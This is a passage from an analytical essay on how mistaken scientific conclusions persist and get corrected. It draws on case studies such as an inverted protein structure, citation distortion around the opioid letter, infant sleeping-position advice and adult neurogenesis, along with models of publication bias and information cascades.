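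Some deference to Chang was reasonable. A crystal structure shows where the parts of a protein are, while most biochemical experiments test this indirectly, and nobody had a rival structure to compare with his. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins in London, said his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". But the 2001 structure had a resolution of only 4.5 ångströms, which Petsko thought made major mistakes all too easy, and it conflicted with much of what biochemists already knew. Reviewers who saw the contradictory papers one at a time could blame each paper, even though the papers together made a strong case against the structure.

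Evidence of the same type changed people's minds. In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher, in Zurich, published the structure of a related transporter. Locher told Miller that he put the two structures on a computer screen and saw within minutes that Chang's was inverted.

### Reading new data in the light of old reports

Clarke's team knew that its results disagreed with the accepted claim, but other researchers may interpret their data to fit what is already in print, and so have no disagreement to publish. In *Microparadigms*, Rzhetsky, Iossifov and colleagues (2006) tried to measure the strength of this influence in molecular biology.

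The text-mining system GeneWays extracted 3.3 million statements, such as "protein A activates gene B", from 78 journals. Statements about the same pair of molecules form a chain in order of date, with 1 for each statement that the molecules interact and 0 for each statement that they don't. A pair's chain might be 1, 0, 1, for example. The collection contains 2.5 million chains.

Neighbouring statements in a chain nearly always agreed, with a correlation of 0.986. This alone doesn't show that earlier reports influenced later ones. The experiments may have been accurate, authors may have repeated what they had read, or most of the pairs that biologists write about may really interact. Rzhetsky and colleagues therefore built a model with a separate quantity for each possibility:

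- Each pair of molecules usually interacts or usually does not, with occasional exceptions.
- An experiment can give a false positive or a false negative, and researchers may leave a negative result unpublished.
- Some statements only repeat an earlier one, with no new experiment.
- A researcher who does run an experiment weighs the result against what others have published. Her own result has a weight of 1, and each earlier statement has a smaller or larger weight, which the team called its *momentum*. Statements on the majority side can have a different momentum from those on the minority side.

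Rzhetsky and colleagues then used a computer to find the values that made the real chains most probable. The momentum of an earlier statement was between 0 and 0.1, so researchers seem to have given their own result at least ten times the weight of any single published one. Majority statements had considerably more weight than minority ones. If the weights add up, it would take more than ten agreeing reports to outweigh one contrary experiment. That is a milder effect than the word "microparadigm" suggests. Still, the first report has an advantage, because it is the majority view until somebody contradicts it. They also calculated that a chain would be most likely to end on the right answer if earlier statements had even less influence.

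Plain repetition may matter more. When the team checked 200 statements about fruit flies by hand, only 107 rested on original experiments. The other 93 looked like further support but added no evidence.

The chains contain less information than their number suggests. The collection had about 843,000 pairs of neighbouring statements, so roughly two-thirds or more of the chains must consist of a single statement, which cannot show any influence. The model also does not account for laboratories that share a faulty reagent, so it may count a shared error as deference. Gully Burns, interviewed by Ganguli in *Microparadigms in cell biology?*, wanted a future version to include details such as cell type, since two conflicting reports can both be right if they describe different cells.

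The model could not determine whether the literature was mostly right or mostly wrong. The chains fitted an experimental error rate below 5 per cent, but they fitted a rate above 90 per cent slightly better (a probability of 0.73 against 0.27 in the full collection). The higher rate is hard to believe, because biologists could make such experiments highly accurate by reversing every answer, but the model cannot rule it out from agreement alone.

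### How citation builds authority

Sporadic inclusion body myositis is a disease in which muscles waste away. According to one theory, patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and this β-amyloid injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how the theory spread. He collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that made a statement about it and mapped the 675 citations among them.

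Ten of the papers contained original data on whether the protein was abnormally present in the patients' muscle. Four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to original data, about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, out of the thousands of fibres in a typical sample.

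All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, which also wrote two of the critical papers. Other researchers cited those two as rarely as the other critical papers, so the bias was against the results rather than the people who reported them. The supportive papers also did not get more citations by appearing many years earlier, since all ten papers were in print by about 1995.

Greenberg found several ways in which the claim gained authority without new data. Authors cited reviews instead of experiments, and 95 per cent of the citation chains in the network passed through four reviews by one research group. Some later papers cited guesses as facts, including the suggestion in early papers that β-amyloid might appear before the other signs of disease. Others cited critical data as support. For example, three papers cited a study as confirmation even though it had found no β-amyloid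 in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

The same habits appeared in grant applications. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health. Of their 23 citations to original data, 20 were to the supportive papers, two misdescribed a critical paper as supportive, and one correctly described critical findings. A claim can therefore influence funding even if no one on the review panel is biased, because the panel reads the applicant's own literature review.

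Greenberg reports that supportive citation chains rose 777-fold between 1996 and 2007, but supportive citations rose only sevenfold. Each new citation of a well-connected paper creates many chains, so the first figure greatly exaggerates how much support the claim gained. He also studied what people believed, not whether the claim was true, and another investigator checked his reading of only 17 per cent of the papers. These limitations don't affect the 50-to-2 imbalance, though it may depend on which papers he counted as critical.

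It is less clear that anyone meant to mislead. Greenberg notes that no review article mentioned the critical data, so many authors may never have heard of them. They may have been in an information cascade, reasonably trusting colleagues who had trusted other colleagues. Even people who know about a contrary result can overlook it. Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, recalls that she used to cite three twin studies in her talks to show that children's language disorders are strongly genetic. For a year or two she left out a fourth study with very different results, although she had worked with its authors and knew it well. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review.

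Surgeons have found a similar citation network in their own field. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the citations in 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned whether the operation worked received two citations.

The best-known example of a distorted citation began with an accurate report, a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. As Becker describes in the *BMJ*, the letter reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received opioids. In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues in Toronto counted 608 citations of the letter. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that about 72 per cent of the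 citing papers used it as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction. Some 81 per cent, or 491 papers by the count in The Washington Times (2017), did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. One paper cited by CBS News claimed that a group of pain patients was "literally at no risk for addiction". Porter and Jick had reported nothing about people who take opioids at home for years.

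Leung and colleagues believe that "this citation pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis" (quoted in NPR Illinois, 2017). It probably did, but the dates suggest that the letter's influence depended on other things. The letter had been in print for about fifteen years when its citations suddenly more than doubled in the mid-1990s, just after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market. In 2007 the drug's manufacturer and three executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. People who already wanted to prescribe or sell opioids needed a reference, and they might have found another if the letter hadn't been available. We can't tell from citation counts alone how many prescriptions it caused.

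### When contradictions are easy to publish

Sometimes an early claim makes its opposite more attractive to journals. A null result on a gene is more interesting to publish if the gene has just made the news. John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos noticed in 2005 that, in genetic research, an extreme first result often led quickly to an equally extreme result in the other direction. They called this the *Proteus phenomenon*, after the shape-changing Greek sea god. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, thought the pattern was probably stronger in basic science than in clinical trials, where he had also seen signs of it.

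A later result can contradict an early claim even if nobody selects it for doing so. If researchers publish a first result because it is unusually large, the next one will probably be smaller. To separate this effect from a preference for contradictory results, Pfeiffer, Bertram and Ioannidis (2011), in *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon*, analysed 1,167 results on 102 genetic variants that might affect the risk of Alzheimer's disease. They estimated the real effect of each variant and how widely results should scatter around it, then worked out how many weak results were missing from the published record.

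Among the earliest studies of a variant, non-significant results were 44 per cent as likely to be published as significant ones. Among later studies they were 84 per cent as likely, an estimate consistent with no bias. The first two years of replications showed the Proteus phenomenon, a bias towards publishing results that contradict the first study. Non-significant results that leaned the same way as the first study were 73 per cent as likely to be published as those that leaned the other way, with a confidence interval from 55 to 96 per cent.

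Both effects seem to be real, but the bias in favour of an exciting first result is much larger and more certain than the later preference for contradicting it. Studies that report a strong effect are more likely to start a literature, and the checks that follow are published less selectively. This helps correct early errors as long as somebody does check, and it fits the record of failed replications in depression research.

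Petsko blamed journals for weak first reports, arguing that they value being first so highly that researchers rush into print. He thought Chang had done this with his blurry data. In his view, the second paper is often more careful and more useful. The Alzheimer's figures are consistent with his argument, although they measure which results are published, not how careful the researchers were.

### How many negative results does a field need to publish?

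Nissen and colleagues built a model to find out when publication bias turns a false claim into an accepted fact. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and journals publish every positive result but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers start with some belief in the claim and update it correctly after each published result, except that they don't know about the unpublished negative ones. Once their belief rises above a high threshold, such as 99.9 per cent, the claim is accepted as fact and research stops. If it falls below 0.1 per cent, they reject the claim.

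In one of their examples, tests come out positive 5 per cent of the time when a claim is false and 60 per cent of the time when it is true. A published positive result is therefore 12 times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by 12. A negative result occurs 95 per cent of the time when the claim is false and 40 per cent of the time when it is true, so it divides those odds by about 2.4.

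Now suppose that the claim is false and researchers test it 100 times. On average they get 5 positive results and 95 negative ones.

| Share of negative results published | Published results | Effect on readers' odds that the false claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 positive, 9.5 negative | Rise about 67-fold |
| 15% | 5 positive, 14.25 negative | Hardly change |
| 20% | 5 positive, 19 negative | Fall about 55-fold |

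If only one in ten negative results is published, more research makes readers more confident in a false claim, even though most of the papers they read report negative results. Nissen and colleagues, who also allow for chance runs of results, find that a false claim will probably be accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20 per cent as likely to be published as positive ones. True claims are almost always accepted, whatever share of negative results is published.

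Demanding stronger evidence does not stop readers from accepting a false claim if each new batch of papers pushes belief in the wrong direction. Readers just need more batches to reach the higher threshold. When tests of a false claim come out positive 25 per cent of the time and fewer than about 30 per cent of negative results are published, a stricter standard makes readers more likely to accept the claim.

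Readers' initial belief usually made little difference in the model. It mattered when standards were lax and experiments unreliable, because a few chance results could then settle the question. This counts against the idea that a first claim wins by persuading people early, and suggests that the selection of later results does more harm. But the model leaves out any effect of belief on the experiments. Initial belief would matter more if researchers interpreted ambiguous data in light of earlier reports, as Rzhetsky and colleagues estimate they do to a small extent, or if firm belief made reviewers stricter.

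In real fields, the publication rate for negative results relative to positive ones falls on both sides of the 20 per cent mark. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, only 3 were published as negative, and another 5 were published as if they were positive. Negative results were therefore published as negative at about 13 per cent of the rate for positive ones. Research on Alzheimer's genes looks much safer, with estimates of 44 and 84 per cent.

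Publishing some negative results may not be enough to stop false claims from spreading if researchers try several analyses and report the best. When Pfeiffer and colleagues reanalysed the genetic data in a standard way, oddly few results were just significant, which is a possible sign of this practice. If the practice raises the real false positive rate from 5 to 25 per cent while readers still assume 5, and a test detects a true effect 80 per cent of the time, journals must publish about 59 per cent of negative results, rather than about 9 per cent, to stop belief in a false claim from rising. Nissen and colleagues find that some false claims would be accepted as fact even if every negative result were published.

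Researchers disagree somewhat about whether journals should publish everything. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* (De Winter and Happee, 2013) simulates a science in which researchers publish only results that differ significantly from the current consensus, and argues that this can be efficient. Nissen and colleagues reply that the advantage depends on counting the resources spent on papers but not on experiments, and that other researchers have persuasively challenged the result. In their own model, publishing more negative results always helped.

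In a second version of the model, the chance of publishing a negative result rose with readers' belief in the claim, reaching 100 per cent when they were certain. This greatly reduced the number of false claims that became accepted as fact, even when negative results on doubtful claims were seldom published. Negative results may have become easier to publish in the same way in evolutionary ecology, where the first papers on whether animals prefer symmetrical mates all reported strong effects and negative findings became more common once the idea was established.

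The Proteus phenomenon works in the same direction, but Clarke had the opposite experience. His results were hard to publish because they contradicted an established claim. One possible reason is the type of evidence. A geneticist who contradicts a famous finding has usually repeated the same test on more people, so reviewers can compare the results directly. Clarke was asking reviewers to believe biochemical evidence over a picture of the protein.

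## How long do mistaken conclusions last, and what ends them?

Geoffrey Chang's inverted protein structure stood for about five years, and the count of 48 human chromosomes stood for more than thirty. Cytologists may have had to wait longer for good evidence, so the difference doesn't show that they were more stubborn than crystallographers. A useful measure of persistence has to separate the time before good evidence is available from the time researchers spend resisting it.

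### When does the clock start?

The time from a claim to its refutation reflects the harm an error does, because a wrong treatment hurts patients whether or not anybody could have known better. But it overstates anchoring, because it includes years when nobody had the instrument that would have corrected the error.

A better measure starts when the evidence was strong enough to change the mind of a reasonable person who knew all of it, and stops when opinion changed. For the chromosome count, this *correction lag* was less than four years.

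The lag between sufficient evidence and a change in expert opinion is hard to measure, because somebody has to decide, usually in hindsight, how much evidence was enough, and opinion rarely changes on a single day. The lag can also look short even when a claim did a lot of damage. If the claim persuades people that a question is closed, they gather less evidence and take longer to accumulate enough. A long lag doesn't prove anchoring either, since people may not have seen the evidence.

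### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome is the sudden, unexplained death of a baby. Sleeping face down greatly raises the risk, yet books on baby care recommended it for decades. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, classified the advice in 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. They also pooled 40 studies that compared the sleeping positions of babies who had died with those of healthy babies.

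Advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts replaced earlier advice to use the back or side. In 1944 a New York pathologist, Abramson, noted that two-thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, and a health campaign warned parents against the position. A year later the paediatrician Woolley tested coverings over babies' faces, including blankets, and reported that only a rubber sheet reduced the oxygen they breathed. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty. The campaign soon ended, but most books continued to favour the back or side until the mid-1950s.

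Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended that babies sleep on their backs in its 1955 edition and on their fronts in its 1956 edition. Spock later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might get a flattened head. Many authors repeated this, although nobody had tested whether front sleeping was safer. The advice therefore spread because of the authority of the people who gave it, and it displaced older advice that was better.

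The first two studies to compare dead and healthy babies appeared in 1965 and 1970, from London and Northern Ireland. Pooled, they give an odds ratio of 2.93 for front against back sleeping (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47), so a baby on its front was roughly three times as likely to die. This result is statistically significant. If we compare the front with all other positions, including the side, the pooled result did not become significant until 1986, with five studies. The lag between the evidence and the change of opinion therefore depends heavily on which comparison we choose and on what counts as a change of opinion.

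| When was the evidence sufficient? | Years to the last book recommending the front (1988) | Years to the British "Back to Sleep" campaign (1991) | Years to consistent advice to use the back (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970, front against back | 18 | 21 | 25 |
| 1986, front against all other positions | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Gilbert and colleagues prefer 1970, but that date is a little early. The London team did not publish its figures for each sleeping position until 1972, and then only as a histogram, so nobody else could have pooled the two studies in 1970. The London study also recorded the position in which dead babies were found but the position in which healthy babies usually slept. Babies move in their sleep, so the two are not directly comparable. Froggatt, who ran the Northern Irish study, doubted his own result because it was significant for the usual position but not for the position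 at death.

On the other hand, parents had no strong reason to prefer the front, so it shouldn't have taken much evidence to make doctors cautious. Gilbert and colleagues reasonably argue that the early results should at least have prompted more studies. Instead, nobody published one on sleeping position between 1970 and 1986, although several researchers were collecting the data. A British team that finished its fieldwork in 1979 didn't publish until 1988. An American researcher, Bergman, may have discouraged others. He found that 85 per cent of the SIDS victims in a large study had been on their fronts, and claimed without control data that this proportion was normal for the community.

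The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts also weakened the evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that front sleeping triples a baby's risk of death, and that among babies who sleep on their backs, 1 in 1,000 die in careful families and 2 in 1,000 in other families. If only the careful families follow the advice, 3 in 1,000 of their babies die, compared with 2 in 1,000 in the other families, so front sleeping looks only 1.5 times as dangerous as back sleeping. If the advice is then reversed and the two groups switch positions, the rates become 1 in 1,000 for the careful families and 6 in 1,000 for the others. Front sleeping now looks six times as dangerous, although it still triples each baby's risk.

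Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. In the studies they pooled, the odds ratio was 2.95 before the advice changed and 6.91 afterwards. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including bereaved parents misreporting the position and researchers being less likely to publish results that contradicted current advice. If they are right, a claim's popularity can hide the harm it causes even when every researcher is unbiased.

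After the campaigns of the early 1990s, SIDS fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that harmful advice caused about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991, assuming the low rate after the campaign would otherwise have applied throughout. They estimate at least 50,000 deaths across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

It is hard to say how much of the lag was due to anchoring. Few people seem to have weighed the studies and rejected them. Researchers mostly treated sleeping position as one risk factor among many and did not combine their results with earlier ones. The first overview came in 1988, the year of the last book to recommend putting babies to sleep on their fronts. The lag looks more like a failure to combine the evidence than a refusal to believe it, but anchoring may have contributed to that failure, because people are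 less inclined to combine evidence on a question they think is settled.

### New neurons in adult brains

In the adult-brain case, the contrary evidence was in prominent journals, and experts argued about it. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who did most to establish that the brain consists of separate nerve cells, wrote in a work translated into English in 1928 that the adult brain's nerve paths were fixed and that "everything may die, nothing may be regenerated." As *Adult Neuroplasticity* records, he added that future science might change "this harsh decree", but his successors tended to remember only the decree.

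The first strong evidence against the belief that adult brains form no new neurons came from Joseph Altman. He injected animals with radioactive thymidine, a building block of DNA that cells take up when they copy their DNA before dividing. A labelled neuron in an adult must have formed after the injection, unless the cell took up the thymidine while repairing its DNA. Altman reported labelled neurons in *Science* in 1962. *Extent and activity of adult hippocampal neurogenesis* describes how he then thoroughly examined the brains of rats and cats because he expected colleagues to reject anything tentative. He found new neurons in the olfactory bulb, the cerebral cortex and part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

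*Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* (Parker, 2018) describes what happened next. A standard textbook on the development of the nervous system stated in 1970, and again in 1978, that there was no convincing evidence of new neurons in adult mammals. In the 1970s Michael Kaplan confirmed much of Altman's work with an electron microscope, which helped to rule out the possibility that the new cells were glia, the brain's supporting cells, rather than neurons. He also found new cells in adult macaques, but reviewers thought some of this work inconclusive and he never published it. In 1984 Kaplan tried to discuss his results with Pasko Rakic of Yale, the leading defender of the view that the adult brain is fixed. Rakic reportedly told him that his cells might look like neurons in New Mexico, but not in New Haven. Altman and Kaplan both eventually left the subject.

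In the 1980s, Fernando Nottebohm's group showed that adult songbirds grow neurons and build them into the circuits for song. Colleagues readily accepted this but thought birds were a special case. Opinion on mammals changed in the 1990s, when researchers began combining BrdU, a quicker label than radioactive thymidine, with stains that distinguish neurons from glia. Several groups then reported new neurons in rats and primates, and in 1998 in humans. Rakic's own laboratory found them in the hippocampus of adult macaques.

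By the longer measure, Cajal's rule lasted about seventy years. The correction lag is roughly thirty years if Altman's results were sufficient, and perhaps twenty if Kaplan's microscopy was needed to complete the case. A strict sceptic could say the lag was close to zero, because only the stains of the 1990s settled which cells were neurons. Parker rejects this, pointing out that Altman had used very thin sections to reduce the same risk of confusion, and that BrdU had its own problems.

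Parker is probably right that the field was slower than the evidence justified. As late as 1991, a major textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*, stated that neurons stop forming early in mammalian development. But stories of a suppressed pioneer call for some caution, because much of the testimony comes from the side that won. Elizabeth Gould and Charles Gross, who argued for the new view, wrote that colleagues had ignored Altman because he was junior. Altman denied this, saying that he had held a faculty post, that many of his opponents were junior to him, and that the field had pushed him aside rather than ignored him. He was among the thousand most cited scientists of 1965 to 1978.

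The sceptics were also partly right. Nearly all neurons form before or around birth, and the evidence for new neurons in the adult cerebral cortex has held up much less well than the evidence for the hippocampus. Jonas Frisén's group at the Karolinska Institute dated human brain cells by the carbon-14 in their DNA and found turnover in the hippocampus but not in the cortex. *Humanised Environmental Enrichment* cites the group's 2013 estimate of about 700 new hippocampal neurons a day, roughly 0.004 per cent of the neurons in the area where they form.

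The question of whether adult humans grow new neurons reopened in 2018, when Shawn Sorrells and colleagues found no young neurons in the adult hippocampus. *The Neurogenic Niche*, a 2026 review, attributes much of the disagreement to how laboratories preserve tissue. Long storage in fixative can hide the protein that researchers use to recognise young neurons. Frisén's group therefore looked at gene activity instead, and in *Identification of proliferating neural progenitors in the adult human hippocampus* (Dumitru, Paterlini and colleagues, 2025) reported finding the dividing cells from which new neurons come.

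They trained a computer program on such cells from six children aged five or under, then used it to search the hippocampus of adolescents and adults. According to The Transmitter's *Machine learning spots neural progenitors in adult human brains*, the program found the cells in 9 of 14 adults, aged 20 to 78, and in 2 of 4 adolescents. Juan Arellano, a neuroscientist at Yale, objected that the cells' gene activity partly resembles that of glial and immune cells. Sorrells noted that many donors had psychiatric or neurological conditions that can affect cell division. The cells might also have formed before birth and matured late. Even Evgenia Salta, who accepts that the cells exist, leaves that possibility open.

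Mhatre and Moore (2026) argue in *Harnessing the stem cell potential in the human hippocampus* that the evidence is already coherent and that the field should stop debating whether adults make new neurons. They cite a 2026 study in *Nature* that found more young neurons in people over 80 with unusually good memories, and fewer in people with Alzheimer's disease. The evidence now favours some formation of new neurons in adult humans, but it is still unclear how many form and whether they matter for memory. Because the field spent decades treating it as settled that adults make no new neurons, it should be wary of concluding too quickly that they make many.

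### Do failed claims lose their influence?

Adult neurogenesis is one case, and the researchers involved still disagree about it. Other researchers have tracked groups of claims after strong contrary evidence appeared, which measures more directly how long correction takes.

In medicine, Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007) looked at claims that large randomised trials had contradicted, such as the claim that vitamin E protects against heart disease. Years after the trials, many of the papers that cited the original studies still favoured the treatment. Those that also cited the contradicting trial were more critical. Some defenders gave reasons for doubting the trial, such as that its patients were different, but papers that still favoured beta-carotene as a protection against cancer tended not to mention the contrary evidence.

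Researchers also keep citing psychology findings after replications contradict them. Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) examined four findings that large multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted. Favourable citations fell only a little afterwards, and most papers that cited the original study did not cite the replication. Von Hippel (2022) compared articles that passed a replication attempt with articles that failed one. Failing made little difference to how often others cited an article, and very few of the citing papers mentioned the replication.

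Citation counts are a rough guide to belief, because an author may cite an old paper for its method, copy a reference from an earlier manuscript, or cite a paper to criticize it. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, instead asked 1,096 psychologists directly. They read summaries of studies that other teams were about to repeat, then estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. Twelve to eighteen months later, they read the replication results and made the same estimates again.

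McDiarmid then calculated how much each psychologist's confidence should have changed, given their starting beliefs and the new data. Their confidence moved a long way in the right direction, but not as far as the calculation required, whether the replication should have raised it or lowered it. The results suggest anchoring, a general reluctance to move far from an earlier judgement, and not much wishful thinking. People who were only protecting cherished findings would have resisted bad news and welcomed good news.

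Some of that reluctance may be justified. The calculation took the replication at face value, but a psychologist might think it had changed something important, or might know of other evidence for the effect. McDiarmid accepts such doubts more readily if people raise them before they know the result. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* found no sign that psychologists became more critical of a replication when its result went against them, or that a personal stake in the finding held them back.

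The citation studies and the belief study are consistent with each other if most researchers never see the correction. McDiarmid's participants were shown the replication results, while researchers in the citation studies had to find them on their own. A contradicted claim may therefore stay in circulation because its refutation doesn't reach people who would be persuaded by it. Authors could also be leaving out replications they know about, and it isn't possible to separate these explanations using citation counts.

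### What brings an error to an end?

So far, new instruments have been the most reliable way to correct mistaken conclusions. Researchers corrected the chromosome count with better slides and the charge of the electron with X-rays, and they found Chang's mistake through a second crystal structure. Parker disputes the general rule. He argues that new tools did not directly cause the big changes of mind in neuroscience, because both sides could use them.

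John Eccles insisted for years that nerve cells in the brain signal to each other electrically, not by releasing chemicals. His friend, the philosopher Karl Popper, encouraged him to state the idea precisely enough for an experiment to refute it. Eccles did, predicting that a certain kind of nerve signal would first excite a neuron and then inhibit it. In the early 1950s he and his colleagues recorded from inside neurons in a cat's spinal cord and saw only inhibition. He gave up the electrical theory so completely that his opponent Henry Dale compared the change to Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus.

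Parker credits Popper more than the equipment, but Eccles could not have made the recording without the very fine glass electrodes that had recently become available. The precise prediction mattered because it left Eccles no way to reinterpret the result. The case also shows that a leading defender of a mistaken conclusion can be the one who ends it.

Max Planck was more pessimistic, writing that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Studies have found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined a related question about everyday science, where no overwhelming discovery forces scientists to change their minds.

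Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper a scientist had led in the last five years of life, they used a search tool to find other papers on the same topic, and treated these as a small subfield. They matched the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive, and compared how publication changed in the two groups after the date of death.

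| Who wrote the papers? | Change in papers per year after the death, relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| People who had written papers with the star | −20.7% |
| People who had not | +8.6% |
| Everyone | +5.2% (not clearly different from zero) |

The newcomers mostly came from other fields and were not the star's established rivals. Their extra papers tended to cite work from outside the subfield and were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that later ranked in the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Activity in the two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the death, and the results held when the researchers separated sudden deaths from expected ones. It is therefore reasonable to treat the death as the cause.

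The effect is modest. At the time of the death, an average subfield contained about 68 papers by non-collaborators, built up over many years, so an 8.6 per cent increase probably means less than one extra paper a year.

The reason outsiders had stayed away is less clear. Fewer than 1 per cent of the stars sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, and Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep others out. They conclude that the prospect of challenging a leader was enough to deter people. Outsiders might also have had a sensible reason to stay away, since less is left to discover on a topic that an excellent scientist is already working on. Gatekeeping seems to matter more after a star's death, when fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's close collaborators controlled access to funding or publication.

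The deaths studied by Azoulay and colleagues show that one person's standing can keep new approaches out of a subfield, which would prolong an error if there were one. They don't show that errors end when the scientists who made them die, because the study counted papers and citations, not corrections, and nobody has shown that the stars were wrong. The person who dies can also be the critic of a mistaken theory. Luigi Galvani, who argued in the 1790s that animals' nerves carry electricity, died in 1798 while Alessandro Volta was still disputing his experiments. In Parker's account, Volta's prestige helped the older theory of "animal spirits" flowing through the nerves to survive for some years longer.

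Scientists' ageing could slow the correction of mistakes long before they die. In 2026 Lingfei Wu, James Evans and colleagues published an analysis in *Science* of 12.5 million researchers active between 1960 and 2020. The Jerusalem Post reports that the average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about one month for every year of their career, which the researchers call the "nostalgia effect". Reference lists also became older between a paper's first public draft and its published version, so peer reviewers may be part of the cause. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) had found that professors cite increasingly older literature from about age 41.

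On these figures, the average age of the papers a typical researcher cites rises by one month a year. If the researcher kept citing exactly the same papers, it would rise by twelve. After thirty years, the cited papers are on average only two and a half years older than those cited at the start, which suggests that most researchers do not stay stuck with the ideas of their youth.

Wu and colleagues also found that scientists produce less "disruptive" work as they age. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it was based on, as though it had replaced that work. However, *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) concludes that this measure may mostly capture how widely a paper's ideas generalise, and *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects it in its title. In any case, a scientist who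 writes fewer disruptive papers may still accept other people's corrections quickly.

### The errors we never hear about

The famous cases are a poor sample of scientific mistakes, because people can only write the history of mistakes that were found, and a mistake that lasted forty years makes a better story than one a colleague spotted in a week. Gilbert and colleagues themselves say that health advice does not usually have so large an effect on deaths.

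Looking only at the mistakes in force at one moment can make errors seem to last longer than they usually do. Suppose a field makes 100 errors, of which 90 last two years and 10 last thirty. The average error lasts 4.8 years. But the short ones add up to 180 years of error and the long ones to 300, so at a random moment we should expect more than 60 per cent of the mistakes in force to be long-lasting. Historians who look for striking examples will favour the long ones even more heavily.

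The known cases may also understate how long errors last, because they leave out errors that nobody has found yet, some of which may be older than any in the history books. We cannot tell from the known cases whether the true average duration is longer or shorter than it looks.

Hindsight also affects which cases we use as evidence. Every established claim has some results against it, and many of those results are wrong. When an experiment at the CERN laboratory seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, physicists kept Einstein's theory and looked for a fault in the measurement, which they found. Had the theory been wrong, people would now cite the same caution as an example of dogma. We can't judge whether a field resists evidence too much without counting the times its resistance was right.

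Replication projects come closer to a fair sample because their organizers choose the studies before anyone knows which will fail. But they still tend to pick prominent findings, and they can follow those findings for only a few years. The psychologists McDiarmid surveyed gave their first and second answers little more than a year apart, so nobody knows whether those who changed their views too little would eventually have changed them enough.

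## How can reasonable researchers settle on a wrong answer?

A mistake may last for decades without anyone being stubborn. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models in which a group settles on a false claim even though its members reason well or are only slightly biased. These models all depend on researchers trusting one another, which is usually sensible.

### When a surprising result is probably a mistake

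Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It can show when a researcher should doubt her own result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 1,000 well-supported claims, of which 980 are true and 20 are false. Researchers test each claim once. The test contradicts a false claim 90 per cent of the time, but because of bad samples, mistakes and chance, it also contradicts a true claim 5 per cent of the time. The tests will contradict 18 false claims and 49 true ones. If all a researcher knows is that her test contradicted a claim, there is a 73 per cent chance (49 out of 67) that the claim is true and her result is wrong.

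Suppose a researcher's experiment contradicts a claim that was 98 per cent certain, which is odds of 49 to 1. The experiment would contradict a false claim 90 per cent of the time and a true one 5 per cent of the time, a ratio of 18 to 1. Because the odds on the claim are higher than that ratio, the result is more likely to be an error than a discovery, and she should suspect her experiment. If the claim had been only 90 per cent certain (9 to 1), she should have believed the same result.

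If other laboratories retest the 67 contradicted claims and make independent mistakes, they will contradict about 16 of the false claims again but only two or three of the true ones, so about 87 per cent of the claims that fail twice will be false. But if a contaminated chemical caused all 49 misleading results and the other laboratories use it too, all 49 will turn up again, and the second test will not help separate true claims from false ones.

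The researcher can accept the old claim on the basis of this calculation and still publish her contradictory result, so that others can combine it with their own. If researchers in her position leave such results unpublished, or report only that they agree with the accepted view, the 18 real discoveries are lost along with the 49 mistakes.

### Copying choices without seeing the reasons

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the standard model of how deference loses information. In the model, people choose one after another between two options. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

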